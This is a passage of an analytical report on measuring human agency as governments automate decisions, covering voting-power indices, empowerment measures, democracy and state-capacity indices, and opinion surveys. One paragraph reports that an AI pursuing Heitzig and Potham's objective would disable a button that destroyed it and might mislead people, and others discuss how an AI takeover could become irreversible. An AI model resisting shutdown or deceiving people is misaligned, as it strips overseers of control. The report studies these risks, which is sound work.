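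There are now four minimal coalitions: the AI with Alma, the AI with Bruno, the AI with Clara, and the three officials together. Before the change, a claim needed the support of at least two people to succeed, but now one is enough if the AI agrees. Two officials who agree with each other can lose to the AI and the third. The composition of the coalitions is more informative than their average size, because the rise in average size from 2 to 2.25 could be mistaken for broader participation.

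### Counting swings

The Banzhaf index measures each participant's influence. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), after Lionel Penrose had proposed a similar measure in 1946. Banzhaf was concerned that people can have votes without having power. On one county board in New York, six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, and the other three members' votes could never change the result.

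To calculate the index, list every combination of participants that could carry a proposal. In each one, find the members who would make the proposal fail by changing sides. Each such case is a swing, and a participant's index is their share of all the swings. Under the new procedure, eight combinations can approve a claim:

| In favour | Whose change of side would defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| AI, Alma | AI, Alma |
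| AI, Bruno | AI, Bruno |
| AI, Clara | AI, Clara |
| AI, Alma, Bruno | AI |
| AI, Alma, Clara | AI |
| AI, Bruno, Clara | AI |
| AI, Alma, Bruno, Clara | Nobody |
| Alma, Bruno, Clara | Alma, Bruno, Clara |

The AI has 6 of the 12 swings and each official has 2, so the AI's index is one half and each official's is one sixth. Under majority voting, each official had 2 of the 6 swings. If the others vote at random, each official's chance of casting the deciding vote has fallen from one in two to one in four, while the AI's chance is three in four.

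If the ministry tried to restore human influence by adding two officials to the panel, but still required every official to oppose the AI to overturn it, human influence would fall. With five officials, the AI would cast the deciding vote in 30 of the 32 ways they could vote (94%), compared with half for two officials. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes fields, such as military applications. The example suggests that such a requirement should specify how many people it takes to overrule the AI, since the number of people on the panel could be misleading.

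The Banzhaf index measures what the rules allow by treating every pattern of votes as equally likely, but officials do not vote at random. If each of the three independently opposed one recommendation in ten, they would all oppose the same one only once in a thousand cases, and the AI would prevail more often than the rules alone suggest. The officials might agree with the AI because it is usually right or because its designers copied their past decisions, and the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

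### Agenda control and Arrow's theorem

Agenda control can change the outcome without changing any coalition. Suppose the three officials have returned to majority voting and must choose a strict, moderate or generous version of a rule on part-time work.

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Strict | Moderate | Generous |
| Bruno | Moderate | Generous | Strict |
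| Clara | Generous | Strict | Moderate |

Two of the three officials prefer strict to moderate, two prefer moderate to generous, and two prefer generous to strict, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If an AI system schedules the votes and the officials vote sincerely, it can produce any of the three results. To get the generous rule, it puts strict against moderate first, which strict wins, and then strict against generous, which generous wins. Every official still has an equal vote and any two of them are still decisive, so a researcher who looked only at the final votes would find nothing wrong.

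Majority voting can produce circular group preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options and a finite number of voters, only a dictatorship meets all of the following conditions. The procedure must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two. Eastaugh explains the result through decisive coalitions, which are sets of voters whose shared strict preferences always become the group's. Under Arrow's conditions, if a decisive coalition splits in two, one of the parts must itself be decisive. Repeatedly splitting the decisive part eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator.

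Moon and Boudreaux define the end state in the RAND model as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, and offer it as a reference point for monitoring how far the loss of agency has gone. But any finite group that satisfies Arrow's conditions already has exactly one minimal coalition, consisting of one member, the dictator, whether or not it uses automated decision-making. The dictator's identity could change, but the number and size of the group's minimal coalitions could not. These two metrics are therefore useful only for groups that violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, such as a committee that votes by majority.

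### Does one coalition mean lost agency?

A group that requires unanimity also has one minimal coalition, which contains everyone. Such a group treats two options as tied whenever its members disagree, which breaks Arrow's conditions because these ties need not form a consistent ranking. Nobody can force a change on anybody else, which is nearly the opposite of lost agency. A single minimal coalition could mean that one AI system decides everything, one person does, or everyone must agree, and only the coalition's membership distinguishes these cases.

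Unanimity does have a drawback, which depends on what happens when people disagree. Requiring every villager's consent to install an automated system strongly protects each of them, but requiring it to remove one lets a single villager keep the system running against the wishes of all the others. The rule that three officials must all oppose the AI works like the removal rule. Researchers should therefore record the default, who can make a change, and who can block one.

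People can also lose all control without reaching the formal end state. Suppose the ministry replaces Alma, Bruno and Clara with three AI systems from different companies, which decide by majority. There are still three minimal coalitions, as there were at the start, but none of them includes a human. So a single minimal coalition isn't enough to show that people have lost agency, and they can lose it without one. A better warning sign would be the share of minimal coalitions that contain people, together with the number of people in each.

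The arrangement of coalitions also does not establish that a loss is permanent. Parliament could restore majority voting by officials if it kept the power to change the procedure. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives other reasons the end state might be irreversible. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly.

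*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how such skills could disappear. It assumes that good decisions combine general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of a person's own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge when they make the effort to learn for themselves. AI that gives them good enough answers reduces this effort, so each person benefits while the shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but very accurate agents do more harm than good, and a community needs to stay above a critical level of general knowledge. These results come from a model, and nobody knows where the threshold would be for, say, benefits law. They offer a reason why better software might make a decision harder for people to take back.

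RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He considers the trend more important than any single delegation, since each one may be sensible. His report with Moon also recommends testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, including whether it still has the expertise to do so.

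*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to treat a deployed AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. Its framework covers collective decisions throughout the development of a machine-learning system, including decisions that an audit of a single new model could miss. This suits the many public systems in which the software has no vote but its designers settled the important questions in advance.

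### How many outcomes can people bring about?

Coalition models describe how a group chooses between options, while another kind of model measures how much difference the choice makes. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and the resulting state of the world. Channel capacity is how much information a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the action is the message sent and the resulting state is the message received.

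Mutual information measures how much knowing an agent's action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The agent's empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information over all possible ways of choosing actions. If the agent has *k* actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is log₂ *k* bits.

Suppose a parliamentary committee can set housing benefit at any of four levels, and whichever it chooses takes effect. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The ministry then introduces an AI system that checks proposals for affordability and lets only two of the four levels reach the committee. Empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The Banzhaf index does not change, because members have the same votes and the same majorities are decisive.

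Poor implementation also reduces capacity. If the benefits office applies the committee's choice between the two remaining levels nine times out of ten and the wrong level otherwise, capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. If it applies the right level only half the time, capacity is zero, because the outcome doesn't depend on the vote.

Klyubin's measure depends on how the researcher divides up outcomes. Four benefit levels one euro apart give the committee 2 bits, while a choice between keeping housing benefit and abolishing it gives only 1 bit. Removing two unlawful options lowers the measure as much as removing two popular ones. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure has no clear connection with whether people can achieve their goals.

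### From one person to a population

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective for AI systems that is meant to protect human power, including a way to combine measures of individual people's power. They first estimate how likely a person is to attain each of a wide range of possible goals, discounting for delay. The estimate allows for human mistakes and for what people expect others to do, and the AI does not need to know anyone's actual goals.

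With the settings that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. Squaring gives more weight to goals that the person can reliably attain. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits, as in Klyubin's measure. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of the four has a sum of 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as having one certain outcome and no choice.

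Adding options never lowers channel capacity, which is Klyubin's measure of power, but a person facing hundreds of options may choose badly. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would limit the number of options for this reason. An AI system that narrowed 400 schemes to 20 good ones could therefore give a claimant more power by their measure and less by Klyubin's.

To calculate aggregate power, each person with *I* bits of power contributes 1/2^*I* to a total, so those with little power contribute most. Aggregate power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this total. If two people have 2 bits each, the total is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and aggregate power is 1 bit. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the total is ½ + ⅛, and aggregate power falls to about 0.68 bits, although the two still have 4 bits between them. The aggregate would stay below 1 bit however much the stronger person gained, so no gain could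 make up for the bit the other person lost.

A parameter, set to 1 in the example, controls how strongly the formula protects the weakest. At 3, taking away one person's last bit of choice outweighs any gains to seven others who started with one bit each. Other formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, and they penalise unevenness in both. Heitzig and Potham prove that their formulas follow from a list of conditions, but the conditions include value judgments, and they acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

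The formula is also difficult to use for monitoring a society because every additional person with finite power lowers the total score. For example, a third person with 2 bits would reduce it from 1 bit to about 0.42. An agency that took on more claimants would appear to disempower people even if nobody's position had changed, so comparisons need a fixed population or an adjustment for its size.

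The formula also starts from individuals, so it would give a high score to a town whose residents each have a wide choice of jobs and homes but cannot stop a motorway they all oppose. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would fit collective self-direction better, in which a group's power depends on its ability to achieve collective goals.

A society can also score highly while losing control over the AI itself. Heitzig and Potham find that a system pursuing their objective would usually let people pause it but would, in most of the cases they analysed, disable a button that destroyed it. If the truth would lead everyone to a worse result, the system might also mislead people about how others will behave. Each of these actions would raise measured power. By Pettit's standard, people in such a society would be relying on the machine's goodwill.

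### Applying the models to an agency

To use the coalition metrics, a researcher would need to know who can propose, approve and block each type of decision, and what happens if nobody acts. Statutes, internal rules and software permissions would supply much of this information. Who holds these powers depends on the level of decision. For a single claim under Spain's electricity discount, the BOSCO program was a minimal coalition on its own, because the supplier's employee had to follow its result. The government and parliament were still decisive for the rule behind the claim. A researcher could therefore find a complete loss of human control or no change at all, depending on whether they studied individual claims or legislation.

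Written rules may also give officials power that they do not use, as with the Dutch student grants officers who accepted the computer's proposals at the press of a button. To detect this, an agency would have to log the AI's recommendation, each official's own judgment before seeing it, and the final decision. The same logs give the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officials change, but without their earlier judgments it is impossible to tell whether officials agreed with the AI or deferred to it. Experienced caseworkers with no formal say can also have influence, if designers adjust a system after hearing from them. Detecting agenda control would also require a record of the options that the software discarded.

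Applying Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires evidence of dependence on people: how long the agency could keep operating if its staff walked out, how many of them could refuse an improper instruction, and how much of the government's revenue comes from people's work. An agency's own files would contain only some of this evidence. Staff numbers alone would be a poor guide, since ten people who can shut down a system may have more leverage than a thousand who enter data.

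Calculating information-theoretic empowerment requires the probability of each outcome given each action. Past records are a weak source for these probabilities, because officials seldom try options that they expect the system to reject. An agency could instead run a copy of its software on test claims, change the policy instructions, and record whether the decisions change as intended. This would test how far the software responds to a new policy, but not whether ministers would dare to adopt one. The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose also requires a model of how people behave and a list of possible goals, which no agency has for a whole population. A more limited version could estimate how likely claimants in different income groups are to achieve a few goals, such as receiving the right payment or getting an error corrected within three months.

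## Country indices of state capacity and democracy

Few agencies keep the records that the coalition and empowerment models need. Country indices are much cruder, but some cover most of the world over several decades, so a researcher could check whether scores change as governments automate. Political scientists designed these indices to measure state capacity or democracy, both of which overlap with collective self-direction.

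### State capacity as a hidden quantity

Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, give 177 states annual scores for state capacity from 1960 to 2015. They define it as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: protecting it from outside threats, keeping order, providing the administration and basic infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. They divide the necessary capabilities into three dimensions:

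- **Extractive capacity** is the ability to raise revenue. One indicator is tax revenue as a share of GDP.
- **Coercive capacity** is the ability to control territory and enforce the law. Indicators include military spending per head and expert ratings of the state's monopoly on force.
- **Administrative capacity** is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate business. Indicators include how often a country holds a census and how good experts think its bureaucracy is.

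Hanson and Sigman use 21 indicators, some of which are relevant to more than one dimension. Officials can collect customs duties at a port, but they need records on millions of people to tax incomes. Hanson and Sigman therefore expect states that get much of their tax revenue from incomes to have more administrative capacity, and states that get much of it from trade to have less.

Capacity is a latent variable, which means that researchers infer it from its effects on things they can observe. Suppose that capacity, *y*, has a world average of 0 and affects two indicators as follows:

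- tax revenue, as a percentage of GDP = 16 + 4*y* + error
- bureaucratic quality, rated from 0 to 4 = 2 + *y* + error

Suppose a country collects 24% of GDP in tax and has a rating of 3. Its tax revenue suggests a capacity of 2, and its rating suggests 1. Tax revenue is less reliable because some governments could collect more but choose not to. If the typical error is 8 percentage points for tax and 1 point for the rating, the corresponding errors in *y* are 2 and 1. Statisticians weight each measure by one over its squared error, so tax gets a weight of ¼ and the rating a weight of 1.

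A Bayesian model also needs a prior, which is an assumption about a country's capacity made before seeing its data. If the prior is that states typically lie about 1 point from the average, it counts as one more observation, with a value of 0 and a weight of 1. The estimate is then (¼ × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (¼ + 1 + 1), or about 0.67. The standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, also happens to be about 0.67. More indicators would reduce both the uncertainty and the prior's influence on the estimate.

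Hanson and Sigman do this for all countries and years together. They must also estimate the numbers given in the example, such as the 16 and the 4, from how the indicators vary with each other. A simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo generates thousands of sets of values that fit the data. A country's score is the average across these sets, and their spread shows how uncertain the score is. The method can handle missing data, which matters because half of the scores use 12 indicators or fewer.

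Hanson and Sigman tried models with one, two and three latent variables, but only the one-variable model consistently reached a stable solution. They conclude that the three dimensions, though distinct in theory, depend on each other in practice, since armies need taxes and tax collectors need a working bureaucracy. The indicators might also be too sparse to separate them. Either way, researchers get a single score and cannot tell from it whether a state has become better at collecting taxes and worse at developing policy.

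### Testing the score

Hanson and Sigman checked their scores in several ways. The 2015 ranking looks plausible, with Somalia, Yemen and the Central African Republic near the bottom. The scores also correlate with similar measures, at 0.91 with the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.66 with an index of political management from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The World Bank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures use some of the same underlying ratings.

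Other tests compared capacity scores with measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a government. In an earlier study, researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and timed their return. About 60% came back. Capacity scores run from −2.31 to 2.96, and among countries with similar incomes, Hanson and Sigman found that one extra point went with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and a return about 69 days sooner. Capacity was also higher where people reported their exact ages in censuses instead of rounding to the nearest five or ten, a sign that the state gives them reasons to know their ages.

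The scores also predicted later outcomes. A score one point higher in 1960 was associated with about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010, after Hanson and Sigman controlled for 1960 income and average levels of democracy and taxation. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real that differs from wealth and democracy.

### A capable state and its goals

The measure leaves out who chooses the state's goals. Hanson and Sigman follow the sociologist Michael Mann, who separated infrastructural power, a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, from despotic power, the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. They measure something close to infrastructural power and exclude despotic power. In *The State Capacity Dataset*, they explain that they rejected indicators of the "functioning of government" because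 these partly reflect elections and democratic accountability. Singapore has one of the 25 highest scores, which suggests to them that the score does not simply reward democracy.

Researchers need to measure state capacity separately from democracy to study, for example, whether democracy strengthens states. This separation also means that the score can rise while popular direction falls. Suppose a government automates income tax assessment, improves its statistics and cancels the next election. Tax revenue, the share of tax from incomes and statistical capacity could all rise, and none of the 21 indicators covers the election. The closest is a World Bank rating of budgeting, which depends partly on whether the government consults the legislature, but it covers only 72 countries.

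More automation would probably raise the score, because software helps states with taxes and record-keeping. Hanson and Sigman found that more capable states already scored higher on a United Nations index of electronic government. The score would still be useful in a study of collective self-direction, because people who pursue common aims through a state need one that can carry them out. The published scores end in 2015, so a researcher would need to extend them.

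### How V-Dem turns ratings into scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, measures who controls the state. Its staff collect facts such as the voting age, but much of the dataset consists of expert judgments. According to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), at least five experts should rate each country on each question, and about two thirds of the experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate.

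A simple average of experts' answers could be misleading. Suppose that Nadia and Tom rate how impartial officials are in two different countries, on a scale from 0 to 4. Officials in the two countries are equally impartial, with a true level of 1.0 on a hidden continuous scale. Nadia gives a 3 to any country above 0.8, while Tom reserves a 3 for countries above 1.3. Nadia's country gets a 3 and Tom's gets a 2 only because the experts' standards differ.

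V-Dem estimates these thresholds with item response theory, a method that educational testers use to estimate students' ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. The estimates require some overlap in what the experts rate. Several hundred experts have rated more than one country, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, called vignettes. If Tom consistently gives the same vignettes lower marks than Nadia, the model can correct for his stricter standard. It also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

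The result is a best estimate with a range of uncertainty, which is wider if experts disagree or few of them rated the country. V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices and includes this uncertainty in the index ranges. In its statement on the March 2026 release, V-Dem put the United States at 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy index for 2025, with a range from 0.51 to 0.62. This is a 68% interval, so under the model the true value has about a one in three chance of lying outside it. The score fell from 0.75 in 2024, a much larger change than the distance from the new estimate to either end of its range.

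### Autonomy from other states

V-Dem's question about domestic autonomy sounds the most relevant to dependence on outsiders. Our World in Data's *Domestic policymaking free from foreign influence* reproduces the wording from the 2026 release. Experts judge whether a state is autonomous "from the control of other states" in its domestic policy. They can rate it non-autonomous (as under colonial rule or military occupation), semi-autonomous (like the Soviet satellite states in Eastern Europe), or autonomous.

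The instructions tell experts to ignore limits from international markets and transnational corporations. A country still gets the top rating if only a foreign company can change the rules in its benefits software. More automation would therefore not change this score, whoever supplies the software.

Under the instructions, experts disregard the limits imposed by a treaty or international organisation only if the state entered freely and is free to leave. A ministry might freely sign a software contract and then lose the caseworkers it would need to manage without the software. Experts would have to consider whether the ministry could leave if its partner were an international organisation, but they do not have to when the partner is a company.

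This exclusion makes sense because V-Dem uses the question to identify colonies, protectorates and occupied countries as far back as 1789. Every modern government has to take some account of markets and large companies, so counting their influence could classify almost every state as semi-autonomous and obscure the difference between, say, occupied France and present-day France. Ordinary dependence on a supplier does not count, but the answer might change if a foreign government ordered its software companies to withhold services until the country changed its policies, because another state would then be exercising control.

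### Agenda control, accountability and impartiality

Other V-Dem items come closer to what democratic theorists say a measure should cover. The 2026 release keeps the relevant surveys, and *Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) describes the items in detail.

The items closest to agenda control concern popular initiatives, in which citizens propose a measure and force a vote on it. V-Dem records whether the law allows them, how many signatures they need and how long organisers have to collect them. These are factual questions about formal rights, and automation would not change the answers. In the imaginary benefits case, even a strong right of initiative would not help voters amend a rule that nobody could state.

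V-Dem's accountability index covers three ways of holding a government to account: elections and parties; legislatures, courts and other oversight bodies; and the media and civil society. One of its more relevant items, executive oversight, measures how likely bodies such as an ombudsman or a prosecutor are to investigate officials who act illegally or unethically. V-Dem lists this among the indicators that fell most in the United States in 2025, so it can change quickly. But an automated system can treat people wrongly when no official has misbehaved, so more automation would probably leave the score unchanged unless V-Dem's experts noticed that oversight bodies could no longer examine how the government made its decisions.

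V-Dem measures impartial administration by asking experts whether officials who deal with ordinary people generally obey the law and treat like cases alike. Automation would tend to raise this score because a program applies the same test to everyone. Spain's BOSCO treated all applicants alike, but experts would have found the question hard to answer because whether its refusals followed the law was in dispute for years. The item is also one of Hanson and Sigman's 21 indicators and has a correlation of 0.80 with their overall score, so any improvement in apparent impartiality would tend to raise measured state capacity too.

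Coppedge and colleagues include two further items relevant to the ability to correct decisions. In the first, experts rate whether people have effective access to justice, including a realistic way to seek redress when public authorities violate their rights. This resembles contestability, but the rating is a national average that one agency's software would rarely change. In the second, experts rate how far governments appoint officials on merit. A benefits office could appoint everyone on merit and still lose its retained expertise if it hired excellent contract managers and no caseworkers.

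A separate V-Dem survey on digital society includes questions about internet censorship, disinformation, online regulation and the government's cyber-security capacity, but none about automated public decisions. V-Dem has an item called "state steering capacity", but it belongs to the historical dataset, which for most countries ends around 1920.

### Effectiveness, steering and readiness

The World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine the views of households, businesses, risk-rating firms and other organisations. It covers the perceived quality of public services and the civil service, the quality of policy-making and implementation, and the credibility of the government's commitment to its policies. More automation would raise the score if services seemed to improve and lower it after a well-known failure. In the version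 that Hanson and Sigman used for comparison, the World Bank set the world average to zero every year, so no score would change if all governments improved equally.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung publishes two sets of ratings that come closer to measuring self-direction. Its Transformation Index covers developing countries and countries that have moved, or may move, towards democracy and a market economy. Experts rate whether the government sets and keeps to strategic priorities, how effectively it implements its policies, and how innovative and flexible it is. The Sustainable Governance Indicators cover richer countries. Their 2022 edition included questions on whether governments monitored their institutional arrangements and changed them to improve their strategic capacity.

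These items resemble Karl Deutsch's idea that a government should be able to learn and change its goals as well as keep to a course. More automation would probably raise the implementation score if policies reached people faster. Its effect on the learning scores is less predictable. Experts may raise them because they see a new AI system as a sign of innovation, even if the system makes later policies harder to introduce. They could lower them if they saw the government struggling to change the system. The items assess the government's ability to learn, regardless of whom it answers to.

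Another Transformation Index question is whether elected representatives have effective power to govern, or whether groups such as the armed forces can veto their decisions. An expert could reasonably count a software supplier as having a veto, although this would be an unusual reading. More automation would not change the score unless experts read the question this way.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks countries in its Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition assesses public-sector adoption of AI alongside policy, governance, infrastructure, the wider development and spread of AI, and resilience. Because adoption is part of the score, more automation tends to raise it. This is reasonable for a measure of how well governments can use AI, but a high score is not evidence that citizens control the AI their governments use. Indices of power over AI address control more directly.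 Earlier editions also included the World Bank's Government Effectiveness score, so agreement between those editions and the World Bank score is not independent confirmation.

### Two states with the same service

Two hypothetical states, Arvia and Belmor, illustrate what these measures can detect. Both have free elections and independent courts, and their automated benefits systems have the same speed, cost and error rate. Arvia's civil servants can change their system's rules within a month. Belmor rents its system from a foreign company, which alone can change the rules and has no obligation to do so. Belmor also has no staff who could replace the system.

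Arvia has more capacity than Belmor by Hanson and Sigman's definition. They describe a state's capabilities as resources and organisational competence internal to the state, and much of the competence used to provide Belmor's benefits belongs to its supplier. But their indicators do not measure who owns that competence. Tax revenue, censuses and territorial control would be the same in both countries. The indicator most likely to differ is a commercial rating of bureaucratic quality, which partly concerns whether the bureaucracy has the expertise to govern without interruptions to services. But a rater would have little reason to lower Belmor's score while its services ran smoothly.

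Now suppose both parliaments pass a law that counts caring for a relative as work. Arvia changes its system, but Belmor's supplier refuses to change Belmor's, so the benefits office there cannot apply the law. Experts who followed the case could lower Belmor's scores for implementation and policy learning, and perhaps for effectiveness and impartial administration.

| Measure | Likely effect of more automation | Before either state tries to change a rule | After Belmor tries and fails |
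|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Rises | Same score | Same, or slightly lower for Belmor |
| Domestic autonomy | Unchanged | Same score | Same score |
| Right of popular initiative | Unchanged | Same score | Same score |
| Executive oversight | Usually unchanged | Same score | Probably the same |
| Impartial administration | Rises if the system follows the law | Same score | Lower for Belmor if experts notice that its benefits office is not applying the law |
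| Government Effectiveness | Rises if services seem better | Same score | Slightly lower for Belmor if the case is well known |
| Bertelsmann implementation and learning items | Implementation usually rises; learning could go either way | Probably the same | Lower for Belmor |
| Government AI readiness | Rises | May differ, but not because of who can change the rules | Little change |

Belmor might even get the higher readiness score if its imported system were part of a larger AI programme. Arvia might score higher if it had a stronger technology industry, but that would not show that its civil servants could change the benefits rules.

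The Bertelsmann items do best in this test, but they may detect the difference only after a failure. If Belmor's ministers know their supplier will refuse a change, they may never propose it. They would then have a good record of implementing policies because they had chosen only those the supplier would accept. A researcher could detect this dependence earlier by reading the contract or asking both countries to make a small trial change.

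### Criticisms of expert coding

Most of these scores depend at least partly on expert opinion, and critics object that experts judge institutions by their results. An expert who knows that a country's economy is growing fast may assume that its bureaucracy is good. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge this problem and add that experts' impressions of distant periods can be inaccurate. They respond by combining expert ratings with figures such as tax revenue and military spending. These figures also have faults, since a low tax share may reflect a political choice and a large army may reflect a war. The objection is serious for automation because Arvia and Belmor have the same results and differ only in their institutions.

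Experts' standards may also differ between countries. V-Dem uses vignettes and overlapping ratings to address this, but Coppedge and colleagues concede that too few ratings overlap, even with experts who rate several countries, to solve the problem fully. They have to make further statistical assumptions. For example, they treat a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year. They also tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings. Only country of origin did so consistently, with experts tending to rate their own countries more harshly.

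Experts' standards could also change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, replied that such indicators miss subtler damage to democracy and reported no evidence that experts had become more pessimistic. A similar dispute could arise over automation, because experts who became more worried about AI in general might lower the scores of countries whose institutions had not changed.

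V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret because some could face reprisals and because governments have an incentive to influence the ratings. Critics can still examine individual experts' answers for 273 indicators, along with estimates of each expert's reliability, through V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026).

Publishing the ratings does not help when nearly all the experts have overlooked something. V-Dem's uncertainty ranges reflect disagreement and missing ratings, so five experts who had never heard of Belmor's contract could agree closely and produce a narrow range around a misleading score. A sixth expert who had read the contract and gave a much lower rating would widen the range a little. If this expert often disagreed with the others, the model would tend to assign the expert a lower reliability and give the rating less weight. This is sensible when the expert is careless, but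 the model cannot directly distinguish a careless expert from a better-informed one.

Adding a new survey question would help more than improving the statistics. V-Dem, which has already added a digital society survey to its existing programme, could also ask experts how easily a government can change the rules in its most important automated systems without its supplier's consent. A vignette based on Belmor would help experts apply the same standard. They would still need to know what the contracts allow and whether anyone in the ministry can make the changes, and many governments do not publish this information.

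## Opinion surveys, policy responsiveness and AI usage data

People whose claims are decided by software will usually know whether anyone answered their complaint, even if experts overlook the software contract. Surveys can measure how much influence these people feel they have. To study whether the public actually has influence, political scientists have compared what it wants with what governments do. Records of how people use AI are a newer source of evidence.

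### Feeling that one has a say

Political efficacy is the feeling that one's own political actions can make a difference. American election researchers introduced the idea in 1954 to help explain why some people vote and others do not. *Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)*, from the German social science institute GESIS, describes how later researchers divided it into two kinds. Internal efficacy is people's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it. External efficacy is their belief that politicians and institutions respond to them. The scale has two statements for each kind, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. One internal statement is about being good at understanding political issues, and one external statement is that politicians care what ordinary people think.

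*Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) tested four new questions on internal efficacy and found that they measured something distinct from both external efficacy and political trust. GESIS cites a 1970 comparison in which internal and external efficacy were moderately correlated in the United States but almost uncorrelated in Mexico, which was then under authoritarian rule. Mexicans could be confident in their political skills, but the government gave them little chance to use those skills.

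AI could produce a similar split in a democracy. A chatbot that explains a bill and helps a voter write to the minister may raise her internal efficacy, even if nobody at the ministry reads the letter. GESIS scores the two kinds separately because researchers who averaged all four statements would miss this.

### What the OECD found

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks questions close to both kinds of efficacy. Its latest survey, carried out in 2025, covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) gives these averages for member countries:

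| Belief | Share who hold it |
|---|---|
| Voting in elections has a moderate or significant influence on government | 68% |
| They are confident in their own ability to participate in politics | 40% |
| Taking part in a public consultation has a moderate or significant influence | 39% |
| Government would probably adopt opinions expressed in a consultation | 32% |
| The political system lets people like them have a say | 31% |

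Switzerland, where referendums are frequent, was the only country in which a majority (65%) felt they had a say. The OECD concludes from the gap between the figures for voting (68%) and having a say (31%) that voting alone no longer makes people feel heard. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since respondents rated voting in words and their say on a scale from 0 to 10. But people can consistently believe that elections decide who governs and that nobody listens between them. In Pettit's terms, such people feel like authors of the laws but not editors. When asked about barriers to having a say, respondents most often chose that elected officials do not care about people like them (40%), while only 21% chose lack of time.

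The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that, across 19 countries that took part in all three surveys, the share of people who felt they had a say was 31% in 2021 and 2023 and 32% in 2025. Governments started thousands of AI projects during this period. The stable share is weak evidence that automation has done no harm, because a national average can hide large changes in small groups. If a new benefits system affected 2% of the population, and the share of them who felt they had a say fell from 30% to 15%, the national figure would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

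Politics can easily produce a larger change than that. Among people who supported a governing party, 38% felt they had a say, compared with 25% of others. If an election raised the share of government supporters by ten points and neither group changed its views, the national figure would rise by 1.3 points without any change in how the government treats anyone. Researchers studying automation therefore need to know how each respondent voted.

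Measuring trust is a poor substitute for asking these questions. The OECD found that 69% of people who felt they had a say trusted the national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they did not. Being heard may make people trust the government, or people who already trust it may assume that it listens. People could also trust an automated system so completely that nobody checked it, and the high trust score would look like a good result.

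The 2025 survey included a new question about AI in government. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents were confident that humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas, and 36% were not. About 43% expected AI to give them better-tailored services, while 35% were not confident in any of the six outcomes listed. These answers are forecasts, and about a quarter of respondents were neutral or did not know. People who have never heard of a system like BOSCO cannot report whether an official can overrule it.

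### From personal control to a community's capacity

Development economists have tried to measure agency more broadly. *Agency and Empowerment* (Ibrahim and Alkire, 2007) proposes a short set of questions for household surveys in any country. Some ask who makes decisions in the household and whether the respondent could make them if she wanted to. Others ask whether she could change things in her own life, and whether people like her can change things in their community.

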